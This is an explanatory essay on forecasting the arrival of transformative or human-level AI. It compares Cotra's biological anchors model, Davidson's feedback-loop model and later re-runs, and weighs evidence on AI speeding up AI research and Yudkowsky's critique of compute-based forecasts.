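For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the model's computing power but cut its parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might be able to do the same, but she doubted they could design such a system soon. The anchor also made the video-game problem look too easy. By its estimate, a model that learned new games would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, yet nobody had made one.

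The evolution anchor multiplies the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by the computation all animal brains perform each second. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10,000 FLOP a second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at once. She thought researchers could succeed with less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest jellyfish-like animals, and its whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution by these estimates.

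She chose the weights by starting with the anchor that needs the most computation and working down. She gave a 90 percent chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough, and an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be. She called the long horizon a "naive default" because it uses fairly standard assumptions and no shortcuts. The three anchors that need the least computation got 35 percent together, and the medium horizon, which she found most likely, got 30 percent, leaving 15 percent for the long horizon.

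These are judgments, and Cotra says other people's could reasonably differ. She could see someone putting the 80 percent figure closer to a third. That would make their median much later than hers, because most of the probability would then be on requirements that nobody could afford by mid-century.

### What a buyer can afford

The other side of the comparison has three inputs. Cotra starts her projection in 2025, after a period when she expected spending on the largest training runs to rise especially fast.

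| Input | Starting point | Rate of change | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Requirement with 2020 methods | Halves every 2 to 3 years | 1 to 5 orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor |
| Chips | 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 | Price halves every 2.5 years | 10^24 FLOP per dollar |
| Spending on one run | $1 billion in 2025 | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |

To estimate how quickly methods improve, she used a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative tasks because researchers had been able to work directly on the image recognition score, whereas nobody had yet trained a model that could perform a transformative task. Later measurements suggest that the rate she assumed was too slow. She allowed the most room for improvement where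 the original computation requirement was highest.

The largest published training run in 2020 had cost about $1 million, so reaching $1 billion by 2025 meant a thousandfold increase in five years. Large technology companies each held about $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more. Cotra concluded that one of them could spend low hundreds of billions on a single run by 2040. Doubling every two years from $1 billion in 2025 gives $181 billion in 2040. The spending limit rises with the economy, which she assumed would grow 3 percent a year.

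### How the two sides give 2052

The table below compares the two sides in three different years. The physical FLOP figures follow from Cotra's inputs if each trend continues steadily to its limit. The probabilities are her model's output, as Epoch AI reports them, and allow for improvements in methods.

| Year | Largest budget for one run | FLOP per dollar | Physical FLOP | Probability that it is enough |
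|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6×10^18 | 9×10^27 | about 8% |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4×10^20 | 2×10^32 | about 47% |
| 2100 | $2.2 trillion | 10^24 | 2×10^36 | about 78% |

The probability passes 50 percent in 2052. By then the largest run would use about 4×10^32 physical FLOP, which exceeds the medians for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors even without better methods. The genome median needs methods about eight times as good as those of 2020, and the medium-horizon median needs methods 77 times as good. Both are plausible after 32 years of the requirement halving every two to three years. The long-horizon median would need methods about 260,000 times as good, and the evolution median 260 million times as good, which is far beyond the largest improvement she allows.

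By 2052, her model's total includes nearly all of the 25 percentage points assigned to the two cheapest anchors, most of the genome anchor's 10, somewhat more than half of the medium horizon's 30, and very little else. For example, 24, 8 and 16 points from these, plus 2 from the lower tail of the long horizon, would add up to 50. The medium horizon affects the median most because it has the largest weight and becomes affordable around the middle of the century.

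Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050. She thought the reasons transformative AI might come before or after the affordability date roughly canceled out, and Epoch AI adds that a round number avoids suggesting too much precision. After varying her inputs, she considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest. The distribution around the median is also wide. *Biological Anchors*, an essay for general readers on Astral Codex Ten, reports a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The chance for this century cannot exceed 90 percent, because she assumes that transformative AI will not arrive before 2100 if no anchor is enough.

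*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts predictions from a forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. The resulting dates for transformative AI were earlier than the participants' own forecasts. The participants may have chosen their inputs carelessly, or they may have expected delays that a comparison of computing costs leaves out. Either way, people can accept many of Cotra's inputs and still reject her date.

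### Uncertainty about the growth rates

Cotra gave the three affordability inputs much less attention than the requirement. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her estimates were still changing and that she had not settled many of them. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett notes that, by her own account, she spent relatively little time on chip prices, methods and spending. He mainly objects that she still entered each as a single number, which he says makes her distribution of dates too narrow.

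In the worked example, a requirement of 10^34 FLOP becomes affordable in 2042 if effective compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. If the growth rate is equally likely to be a third lower, 0.39, or 50% higher, the date is equally likely to be 2051, 2042 or 2037, even though uncertainty about the requirement hasn't increased.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, replied that added uncertainty also raises the chance of early dates. In the example, the probability that a buyer can afford the training run by 2037 rises from zero to one in three, while the median stays at 2042. Something similar would probably happen in Cotra's full model. In the early 2030s a buyer can afford only the cheapest of the possible requirements, so faster growth than expected would raise the probability more than equally slow growth would lower it. Late in the century the effect would reverse, because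 most of the requirements anyone could ever meet would already be affordable.

Barnett's objection is correct, but it is no reason to expect AI later than Cotra did. Modest error bars would also have been too narrow, because the fastest growth rate in the example is 3.9-fold a year, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes a rate of 10.7-fold a year from later data.

### Cotra's later dates

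Two years after the report, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She put the chance at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 (up from 15 percent) and 60 percent by 2050.

Her three main reasons were that she had lowered her bar for what would count as transformative, she thought it more likely that developers could reach that bar with short-horizon training, and AI had improved surprisingly fast. In the other direction, she considered possible regulation and the huge investments the largest runs would need.

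The change of view about horizons could explain much of the ten-year move. The short-horizon median is about 3.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon one, a difference of nine years at the 2.5-fold growth rate. A forecaster who moved only some of the weight from medium to short horizons would get a smaller shift. The lower bar would account for part of the rest, because a less capable model takes less computation to train.

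The new probabilities imply that the chance of having transformative AI rises by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point a year through the 2040s. If 2040 came without transformative AI, the chance of it arriving in the next decade would be only 20 percent. Some decline in the yearly rate makes sense, because spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s and the remaining probability is on much larger requirements. But better chips and methods provide more than half of the growth in her model, and they continue to improve after spending slows. A decline this steep needs another reason, such as a belief that if large models have not worked by 2040, they probably never will.

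Cotra has since moved her forecast earlier again. Commenting on another researcher's forecast, she gave a 25 percent chance by about 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2031 or 2032. In her 2020 model, the probability was about 5 percent by 2028 and 9 to 11 percent by 2031 or 2032. The comparison overstates how far she has moved, because the newer forecast is for a considerably weaker milestone than AI with the effect of an industrial revolution. The older dates were also for when someone could afford the training run, which might be some time before anyone finished it.

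## The view that AI itself speeds up spending and research

In Cotra's model, the growth rates for chips, methods and spending don't depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson thinks this makes her date too late. AI should be able to do some of a professional's work long before it can do all of it, and developers can use the earlier AI to attract investment and speed up their own research.

His 2023 report for Open Philanthropy keeps Cotra's range of estimates for the computation required but replaces her fixed growth rates with an economic model. It forecasts human-level AI, a higher bar than the transformative AI she forecasts.

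### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that an organization could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if it made this a priority. In his central case, a training run with 10^32 FLOP of effective compute produces AI that can do 20 percent of tasks, and a run with 10,000 times as much, 10^36 FLOP, produces AI that can do them all.

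Davidson considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, because the evidence is thin and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor, GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, would cover the gap. He gets a smaller estimate, about two, from comparing human brains. By his reading of the data, a brain with 10 percent more computing power goes with about five more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", he reckons that ten times the computing power would add 120 points, and a model ten times as large takes roughly a hundred times as much computation to train, which is two orders of magnitude. The gap is more than five orders of magnitude if short-horizon training is enough for the easiest fifth of tasks but the hardest need horizons of a month.

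### One turn of each loop

The investment loop speeds up when AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks. Davidson assumes that investors then "wake up" to how much money advanced AI could make. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit, and total spending on chips doubles every three years. If the limit is still far off, the budget for the largest run grows about 14-fold in two years, compared with twofold in Cotra's model. Davidson's curve relating effective compute to tasks implies that this 14-fold increase would raise the share of tasks AI can automate from 6 percent to about 18 percent, before counting any improvement in chips or methods.

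AI also enlarges the economy that pays for the chips. Davidson estimates that automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion. If spending on chips rises in proportion, the training budget grows by a tenth. This is far smaller than a 14-fold increase, so at this stage the investment loop depends mainly on what investors expect AI to earn.

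In the research loop, AI does part of the work of improving chips and methods. If AI takes over half the tasks in AI research, the human researchers can all move to the other half, which doubles the work done on each of those tasks. Developers can also run many more AI workers than there are researchers, so more work gets done on the automated half too, though the tasks that still need people limit how much this helps. Davidson estimates the total gain at twofold to eightfold. The estimate is 1.2-fold to twofold if AI automates 20 percent of tasks, and fourfold to about sixtyfold if it automates 75 percent.

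He expects effective compute to grow by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year without AI's help, with better methods contributing about 0.13 of that. When AI can do half of all tasks, 2.3 orders of magnitude remain, which would take 5.7 years at that rate. If AI doubles the pace of research on methods, it would take 4.3 years, and if AI makes that research eight times as fast, 1.7 years. These times are too short if discoveries get harder to make, and too long if AI also speeds up chip design.

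In the full model, AI's contribution cuts the time to cross the four orders of magnitude from about 12 years to about five. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, and the median time fell to about three years, partly because many simulations had a smaller gap.

### How far the loops move the date

The simulations give a median of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model. Davidson used Cotra's estimates of how much computation is needed, so the ten-year difference comes from other assumptions. He attributes about six of those years to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and about two to the faster rise in spending.

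Those two figures come from a comparison at a single requirement, so they don't add up to ten. In the simulations, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by running the finished model for longer on each problem, which moves his best-guess date about five years earlier. He also raised the requirement tenfold to match his higher bar, which moves the date later.

| Requirement in FLOP, 2020 methods | Gap in orders of magnitude | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
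|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The loops save the most time in the bottom row, where the gap is widest. If the final requirement is fixed, a wider gap means moderately useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up spending and research. The date still depends a good deal on the requirement. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31, the median date moved to 2034.

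A critic who read the model's code found that investors in the model wake up about two and a half years earlier if a forecaster raises the computation needed for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and leaves the 10^32 needed for 20 percent of tasks unchanged. The code stretches the whole curve, including the part below 20 percent, so the computation needed to automate 5 percent of tasks falls about twelvefold, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks.

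Davidson replied that if tasks above the 20 percent mark are close together in difficulty, we should expect the same of tasks below it. That is a fair default for someone who knows little about either group, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has a specific reason to think the hardest tasks are harder than this implies. The critic's broader complaint is that Davidson never argues that the world works like his equations. Davidson answers in his report that even if "percentage of tasks" describes reality badly, he knows of no better way to represent steady improvement from almost no tasks to all of them, and that a skeptic can treat it as an arbitrary scale. But an arbitrary scale is not enough for the investment loop. Investors respond to money, so the 6 percent has to correspond to something AI could earn.

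### The 2025 re-run

In 2025 John Crox re-ran the model with newer data. He started from its interactive version, which predicted full automation in 2040, and made two changes.

First, Crox replaced the model's 2.5-fold annual growth in effective compute with the 12-fold rate from Epoch AI's data, in which physical computation alone grew four- to fivefold a year. Second, he lowered the requirement. He assumed that the best AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much further there was to go.

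| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Interactive model before the changes | 2040 |
| Faster growth of inputs only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date is around 2030, the average of a central scenario (2027 or 2028), an aggressive one (2026) and a conservative one (2035). In the central scenario, he assumed that the growth of training runs would slow to 2.5-fold a year by 2030 because they would otherwise become too expensive.

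The feedback loops have a much smaller effect in Crox's version than in Davidson's. Crox calculates that AI trained in 2029, in data centers costing about $50 billion, would reach full automation without any help from earlier AI. With that help, full automation would come one or two years sooner. Most of the shift from 2040 comes from the faster growth that Epoch AI measured and from the lower requirement.

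The estimate of 2.5 percent is a judgment. Crox put the best models of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. On Davidson's curve, going from 1 percent of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 2.5 percent to all of them takes a little over five. That gives a requirement of 2×10^32 FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of Davidson's central figure.

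Crox had some evidence that AI was doing useful research work by then. METR, an organization that tests AI on long tasks, had found that the best models scored about as well on research engineering problems as people did in four hours. But there is no established way to convert such a score into a share of research tasks weighted by value. As a check, he reasoned that automating 1 percent of tasks by value would be worth about $500 a month to a researcher paid $500,000 a year, which such a person seemed likely to pay. A tool can be worth that much without automating any task, though, if it makes someone slightly faster at everything.

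The exact percentage affects the date less than the curve does. If AI could do 1 percent of research tasks in 2024 instead of 2.5, the requirement rises fivefold, which adds about eight months at 12-fold annual growth. If the curve is two orders of magnitude longer than Davidson thought, the delay is nearly two years, and more if growth slows. Davidson's curve ends at 10^36 FLOP, and if that endpoint is 5,000 times too high, there isn't much reason to trust the slope leading up to it. The error could also make the date even earlier, because Davidson expects a lower requirement to come with a smaller gap.

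### Investment as a choice

Davidson says his treatment of investment is makeshift. He assumed that spending speeds up once AI can perform 6 percent of tasks, and his model doesn't account for whether a training run is worth its price.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes that decision part of the calculation. A planner who foresees the results divides the economy's output between consumption now and investment in chips, research and other capital. The planner values future consumption less than present consumption and chooses the path that gives consumption the highest total value. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $100 billion of extra consumption in five years is worth $78 billion today, so the planner would spend up to $78 billion to get it.

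The investment produces effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation then increases output, and part of the increase goes back into AI. Willingness to pay is usually an assumption in the cost-threshold argument, but in this model it follows from what AI is expected to add. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand chip production quickly.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes another forecasting model, reports that *GATE* gives 2034 for human-level AI with its median settings. However, *GATE*'s benevolent planner is a poor stand-in for a company because it counts every benefit to society, not only those a company can charge for, so real investment might be lower. *GATE* has an optional setting for this, and another for investors who don't know how much computation automation will take and learn as they go. That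 uncertainty would probably reduce early spending. Rivalry could increase it, if companies invest for fear that a competitor will reach human-level AI first.

### A requirement taken from a trend

*GATE* and Davidson's model start from brain-based estimates like Cotra's. The AI Futures model, published in December 2025 by a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, instead estimates the requirement from the record of AI progress. The group argues that by 2025, the speed of AI's improvement on benchmarks was better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

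They use METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. They extend this trend to the horizon they think AI would need to replace a project's whole coding staff, and use the effective compute at that point as the requirement for the milestone. The model then tracks how well AI chooses and interprets experiments, which the group calls research taste, until AI can do all AI research without people.

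Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2030, a year later than the model gives with his settings. He expects AI that can take over all AI research to arrive in 2031. Lifland moved the model's estimate from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. These milestones concern AI research, and AI that can do the rest of professional work may take longer.

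Using a trend avoids having to estimate the brain's computing power, but the forecaster still has to choose where on the trend to stop. Kokotajlo is unsure whether a horizon of one month is enough or AI would need 100 years. The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. The group expects each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the last, and with Kokotajlo's settings this gives 2029 for automated coding. If the doublings instead keep a constant pace, the same settings give 2034, or 2030 at the faster pace of recent years.

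The data needed to extend the trend may also be running out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

The group's revisions show that its forecast is sensitive to how much AI speeds up research. Its previous model, from April 2025, predicted superhuman coding up to five years earlier than the current one. About two of the five years came from reducing the effect of AI on research before superhuman coding. The old model had left out that discoveries get harder to make over time, and an error in its code had exaggerated the help from early AI. Another year came from accounting for the fact that research needs computing power for experiments as well as people.

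### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies report large increases in how much their researchers use AI. At Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By late August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using about $600 worth of AI a day, up from almost nothing in February, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000, or 30 percent of the salary in Crox's check. But a researcher can spend a lot on AI that contributes little, and an engineer can merge a lot of code that doesn't make the next model better, so these figures don't show that AI's share of the work has risen far above 2.5 percent.

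Estimates of the effect on productivity are lower and vary widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a METR survey in which technical workers said they got 1.4 to 2 times as much done with AI, and an Anthropic document that gives a figure of about four times. They consider the upward trend clear but the size of the estimates hard to interpret. Self-reports are probably too high, because an earlier METR study found that people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

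Faster coding also leaves other steps as the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 100 times as fast, the project goes only about twice as fast.

AI does less well when it has to find improvements by itself. The Decoder reports that METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at roughly $2,500 for each further 1 percent. The AI agents started from a highly optimized version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, following a common observation that AI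 has so far found only the low-hanging fruit of AI research. The contest was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the research loop can keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of methods raises the index by about 4.5 points, and that this doubling takes twice the research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. The gains that engineers report suggest the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so 4.5 points make research about 1.5 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining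 yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion could be wrong because the 15 percent threshold is uncertain. The threshold is based on methods becoming three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a tenfold estimate, which would lower it to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they find. A 2.5-fold estimate would raise it to about 18 percent. The threshold would also be higher if total research effort has grown faster than the threefold a year they assume. That is possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

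A feedback loop can bring the date forward even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose people make methods twice as efficient. At 9 percent per point, the resulting better AI leads to a further 1.5-fold gain, then a 1.3-fold gain, and so on, until methods are about five times as efficient. This would take years, and it assumes the 9 percent figure continues to hold. Davidson's argument for an earlier date therefore doesn't depend on explosive acceleration. The AI Futures model has a similar result for the period after AI takes over all AI research. With median settings, if only research taste kept improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before, although in 38 percent of simulations the doublings came faster and faster.

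A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the loop as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the labor or twice the computing.

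The acceleration might also be confined to work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster. AI could then make AI research much faster without getting much better at jobs where good data is scarce and success is hard to judge. Effective compute would rise quickly, but each tenfold increase would yield less progress than before toward AI that can do all of a professional's work. A date based on the old relationship between compute and tasks would be too early.

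## The view that missing knowledge, not cost, sets the date

Cotra's and Davidson's models both need an estimate of how quickly better methods will reduce the computation required. Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can make that estimate decades ahead. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on what researchers discover, and that Cotra's calculation is almost no help in predicting when they will discover it. His own median guess, "well before 2050", is earlier than Cotra's.

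### Computation and knowledge

According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building a mind, and how much computing power they would need to build one with that knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs of available computing power, but no comparable measure of knowledge and almost no idea how much computation a given discovery would save. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, so at some point the available supply will be enough. He accepts this as a reason to expect human-level AI eventually, but says it can't be used to predict the year.

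Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose someone estimates that the minimum is now 200 and that the smartest living people have an IQ of 190. The law then puts the danger 15 years away, but this calculation depends entirely on the figure of 200, which somebody made up. Cotra also divides a gap by a rate, and in his view her estimate of the computation required is no better founded than the 200.

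Cotra's evidence for her requirement came from the brain. Yudkowsky answers that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody forecasts that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Chips and neurons use energy too differently for that comparison to be informative. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people find the computation comparison plausible only because they know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

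Some of the differences are known. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel much of what a chip could do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. The brain also uses roughly half a million times as much energy per computation as physics requires at its temperature, and he doubts that evolution did much better with the brain's software. He concludes that a skilled enough designer could build a mind using less computation than the brain does. Because this is only a claim about what is possible, it can't be used to predict when anyone will be skilled enough.

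In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he would take forecasts based on power use seriously if power use had tracked AI progress as well as computation has. That would require AI to get steadily better as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and begin to recognize images and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

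This is a good answer to the claim that the brain is irrelevant, but the animal comparisons behind it are loose. Cotra judged DeepMind's StarCraft program about as impressive as a honeybee, which has similar computing power. In *Biological Anchors*, his review of her report, Scott Alexander asks what the two are supposed to be equally impressive at, since they do different things.

Yudkowsky also points to earlier forecasts. In 2008, supercomputers reached Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's power, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky cites a rule from the writer Charles Platt that people always forecast human-level AI thirty years ahead, which roughly fits Cotra's date of 2052, 32 years ahead of her forecast.

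The rule is weaker evidence than it sounds. When Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, it matched the rule poorly. The match improved when he excluded forecasts later than 2100, a choice he admitted was arbitrary, and the median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years ahead. Forecasters have since stopped following the rule. By early 2026, most of the dates under discussion fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

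### Why he expects earlier dates

Yudkowsky thinks the unpredictability of discoveries favors earlier dates, because researchers actively look for cheaper methods. Cotra estimated the cost of training a network with 300 trillion parameters. Yudkowsky thinks that if human-level AI arrives in 2040, its builders will have found a method that nobody knew in 2021 and will never have paid for that training run.

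To show how new ideas tend to change the amount of computation needed, he compares two quantities that he considers bad anchors. The first is the computation needed to produce a mind by simulating evolution, which requires no knowledge of how minds work and would take around 10^43 operations by his estimate. The second is the computation one brain uses, which would be roughly enough for someone who knew how to build a mind directly. Gradient descent, the method that trains today's networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors, had already cut about ten orders of magnitude from the evolutionary figure. He expects further discoveries to bring the requirement closer to that of a single brain, though he warns against using the trend to pick a year.

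New ideas can also raise the cost. As *Biological Anchors* points out, deep learning, which trains large networks with many layers, uses far more computation than Moravec imagined AI would need, and his forecast proved too early. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody adopts a more expensive method while a cheaper one still works. But that answer depends on there being a cheaper method that works, and researchers turned to deep learning because the older methods had stopped improving.

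The imaginary Open Philanthropy in the dialogue objects that if current methods might fail at any scale, Yudkowsky can't also be sure that Cotra's date is too late. He concedes that there is "some justice" in the complaint. He thinks her method gives almost no information about the date, but for separate reasons, which he does not set out in full, he also thinks her dates are too late.

### The upper-bound reply

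Cotra had anticipated part of the critique. In passages that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes, she says she is estimating when one expensive method will become affordable, and that by then somebody may plausibly have built transformative AI by "that route or any cheaper route". On this reading, a new idea can only make the date earlier, so the date she calculates is a rough upper bound. Karnofsky thinks most of Yudkowsky's essay attacks an assumption Cotra never made, that today's methods will be the ones to succeed.

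Cotra still treated her date as a central estimate. She expected her model to overstate the probability for the next few years, when a lack of data or testing might hold developers back, and to understate it for late in the century, when researchers would probably have found another method.

The bound holds only if the expensive method works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He guessed that the design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level people then expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work, given decades of further innovation.

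Suppose Cotra is right that the expensive method has a 47 percent chance of being affordable and sufficient by 2050, and that researchers have an independent 30 percent chance, a figure invented for illustration, of finding a cheaper one by then. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If the expensive method has only half the chance she gives it, the total falls to 46 percent, close to her original 47. Yudkowsky's two doubts therefore push the date in opposite directions, and his view implies an earlier date than Cotra's only if new ideas come fairly soon.

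Karnofsky notes that he offers little argument that they will. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and AI researchers may have changed methods more often before 2012 because the old ones weren't producing progress.

### When computation gets cheap

Even if human-level AI needs a new idea, cheap computation might produce it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, points out that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labor going into AI had grown by only a few. More computation lets researchers run more experiments and makes some methods worth using for the first time. Alexander found this one of the two most persuasive points in the debate and summarized it as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". If the new idea comes soon after the computation becomes affordable, the affordability date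 is useful even to someone who expects the method to change.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, tried to separate the contributions of hardware and software to progress in chess. He first considered what it would take to match the program that won the world computer championship in 1995. Hardware mattered more by this measure, because modern hardware could do it for less than a thousandth of the cost, while modern software would still need about a fiftieth of the computation. But software mattered far more for reaching the level of 2015, because he found that the old software could not get there with any amount of computation.

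Mark Xu, another commenter, suggests an explanation that fits both results. Each method has a range over which more computation helps. Within that range, a better method reduces the cost by a moderate factor. Beyond it, more computation barely improves the old method, and only a new one can benefit from it.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a contest in which Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the outputs of 107 models. A team today would train one larger model, but in 2007 nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into much better results.

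Cheap computation made some old ideas work, but only after researchers had learned how to train deep networks. A forecaster doesn't know how far the current method can go. In 2022, Alexander thought Cotra's report deserved some weight, but it hardly changed his mind because her date was so close to what he already believed. He thought Yudkowsky's objections mostly made the date more uncertain, rather than clearly earlier.

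### Does the date depend on cheaper chips?

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different objection, that Cotra's model is mainly an elaborate way of assuming that chips will keep getting cheaper. If they do, buyers can eventually afford almost any method, even one as wasteful as simulating evolution. Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful because it turns the assumption about chips into a date.

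Alexander's comparison is too generous, because chip progress is much more likely to stall than a meteor is to strike, and Cotra's results for the whole century depend on that progress. Her largest budget in 2100, $2.2 trillion, buys 2×10^36 FLOP. If chip prices had stopped falling in 2025, it would buy only 9×10^29. Even with methods a thousand times as efficient, the most she allows for the medium-horizon anchor, the run would be more than 30 times too small for that anchor's median requirement, so her model would probably never reach 50 percent.

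Cheaper chips matter much less if effective compute grows as quickly as it has since 2020. In the worked example with a requirement of 10^34 FLOP, removing all progress in chip prices moves the date from 2042 to 2050 at the slower growth rate. At the faster rate, it adds less than a year if spending keeps growing as before.

Alexander does think nostalgebraist was right about the more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers its author has hardly studied. Nostalgebraist mentioned the rate of algorithmic progress almost as an aside, and it turned out to be the number that mattered most.

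### The record so far

In February 2026, Alexander judged that methods had not changed on the scale Yudkowsky had in mind. Performance kept rising fairly regularly as developers used more computation, and they could still express the gain from better methods as a multiple of that computation. Correcting only Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would have brought her model close to the dates people now expect. This favors her framework, since correcting one input shouldn't improve a worthless calculation so much.

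Yudkowsky did better on the date. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed fairly soon or researchers would find something else before 2050, and Alexander thinks the first possibility is coming true. But human-level AI does not yet exist, so Yudkowsky has succeeded only in that other forecasters have moved toward his view. His guess about a plateau looks wrong, because models have gone well beyond GPT-4.

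The calculation has already failed one test in Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that even an improvement within deep learning would make it obsolete if costs halved in much less than two years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a threefold annual improvement, which halves costs in under eight months. Cotra's defenders can fix the calculation by changing one number, but they could not have known the right number in 2020, which was much of Yudkowsky's complaint.

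Yudkowsky has since written that his critique was "clearly correct in retrospect", and that Open Philanthropy should not have relied on the report. Kokotajlo, who regards his own work as building on Cotra's, said he had replaced the values he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo said working with the model had changed his intuition, not the other way around.

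Both accounts may be true of different people. Forecasters' freedom to choose their inputs is a weakness, but it shrinks as researchers measure those inputs. By 2026, researchers had measured the growth rates far better than what human-level AI would require.

### Is reasoning at length a new idea?

Starting in 2024, developers trained models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, by rewarding attempts that reached a correct result. At about the same time, the length of tasks that AI could complete began to rise faster. Alexander considers this change interesting but too small to count as the kind of new method Yudkowsky predicted.

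Reasoning models arguably fit Yudkowsky's expectation that future AI would use computing power differently than Cotra imagined. They use more of it after training, while working on each problem, and the requirement in Cotra's model covers only training. However, developers still build these models from large neural networks and train them by gradient descent, so nobody had to abandon the existing approach.

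Neither side said beforehand how to classify a development like training models to reason, and the classification affects how well each has done. If it is ordinary algorithmic progress, Cotra's framework has held up and Yudkowsky's guess about a plateau was wrong. If it is a new method, Yudkowsky was right to expect one, and the plateau remains untested because developers changed methods before they had scaled the old one to the size of a brain.

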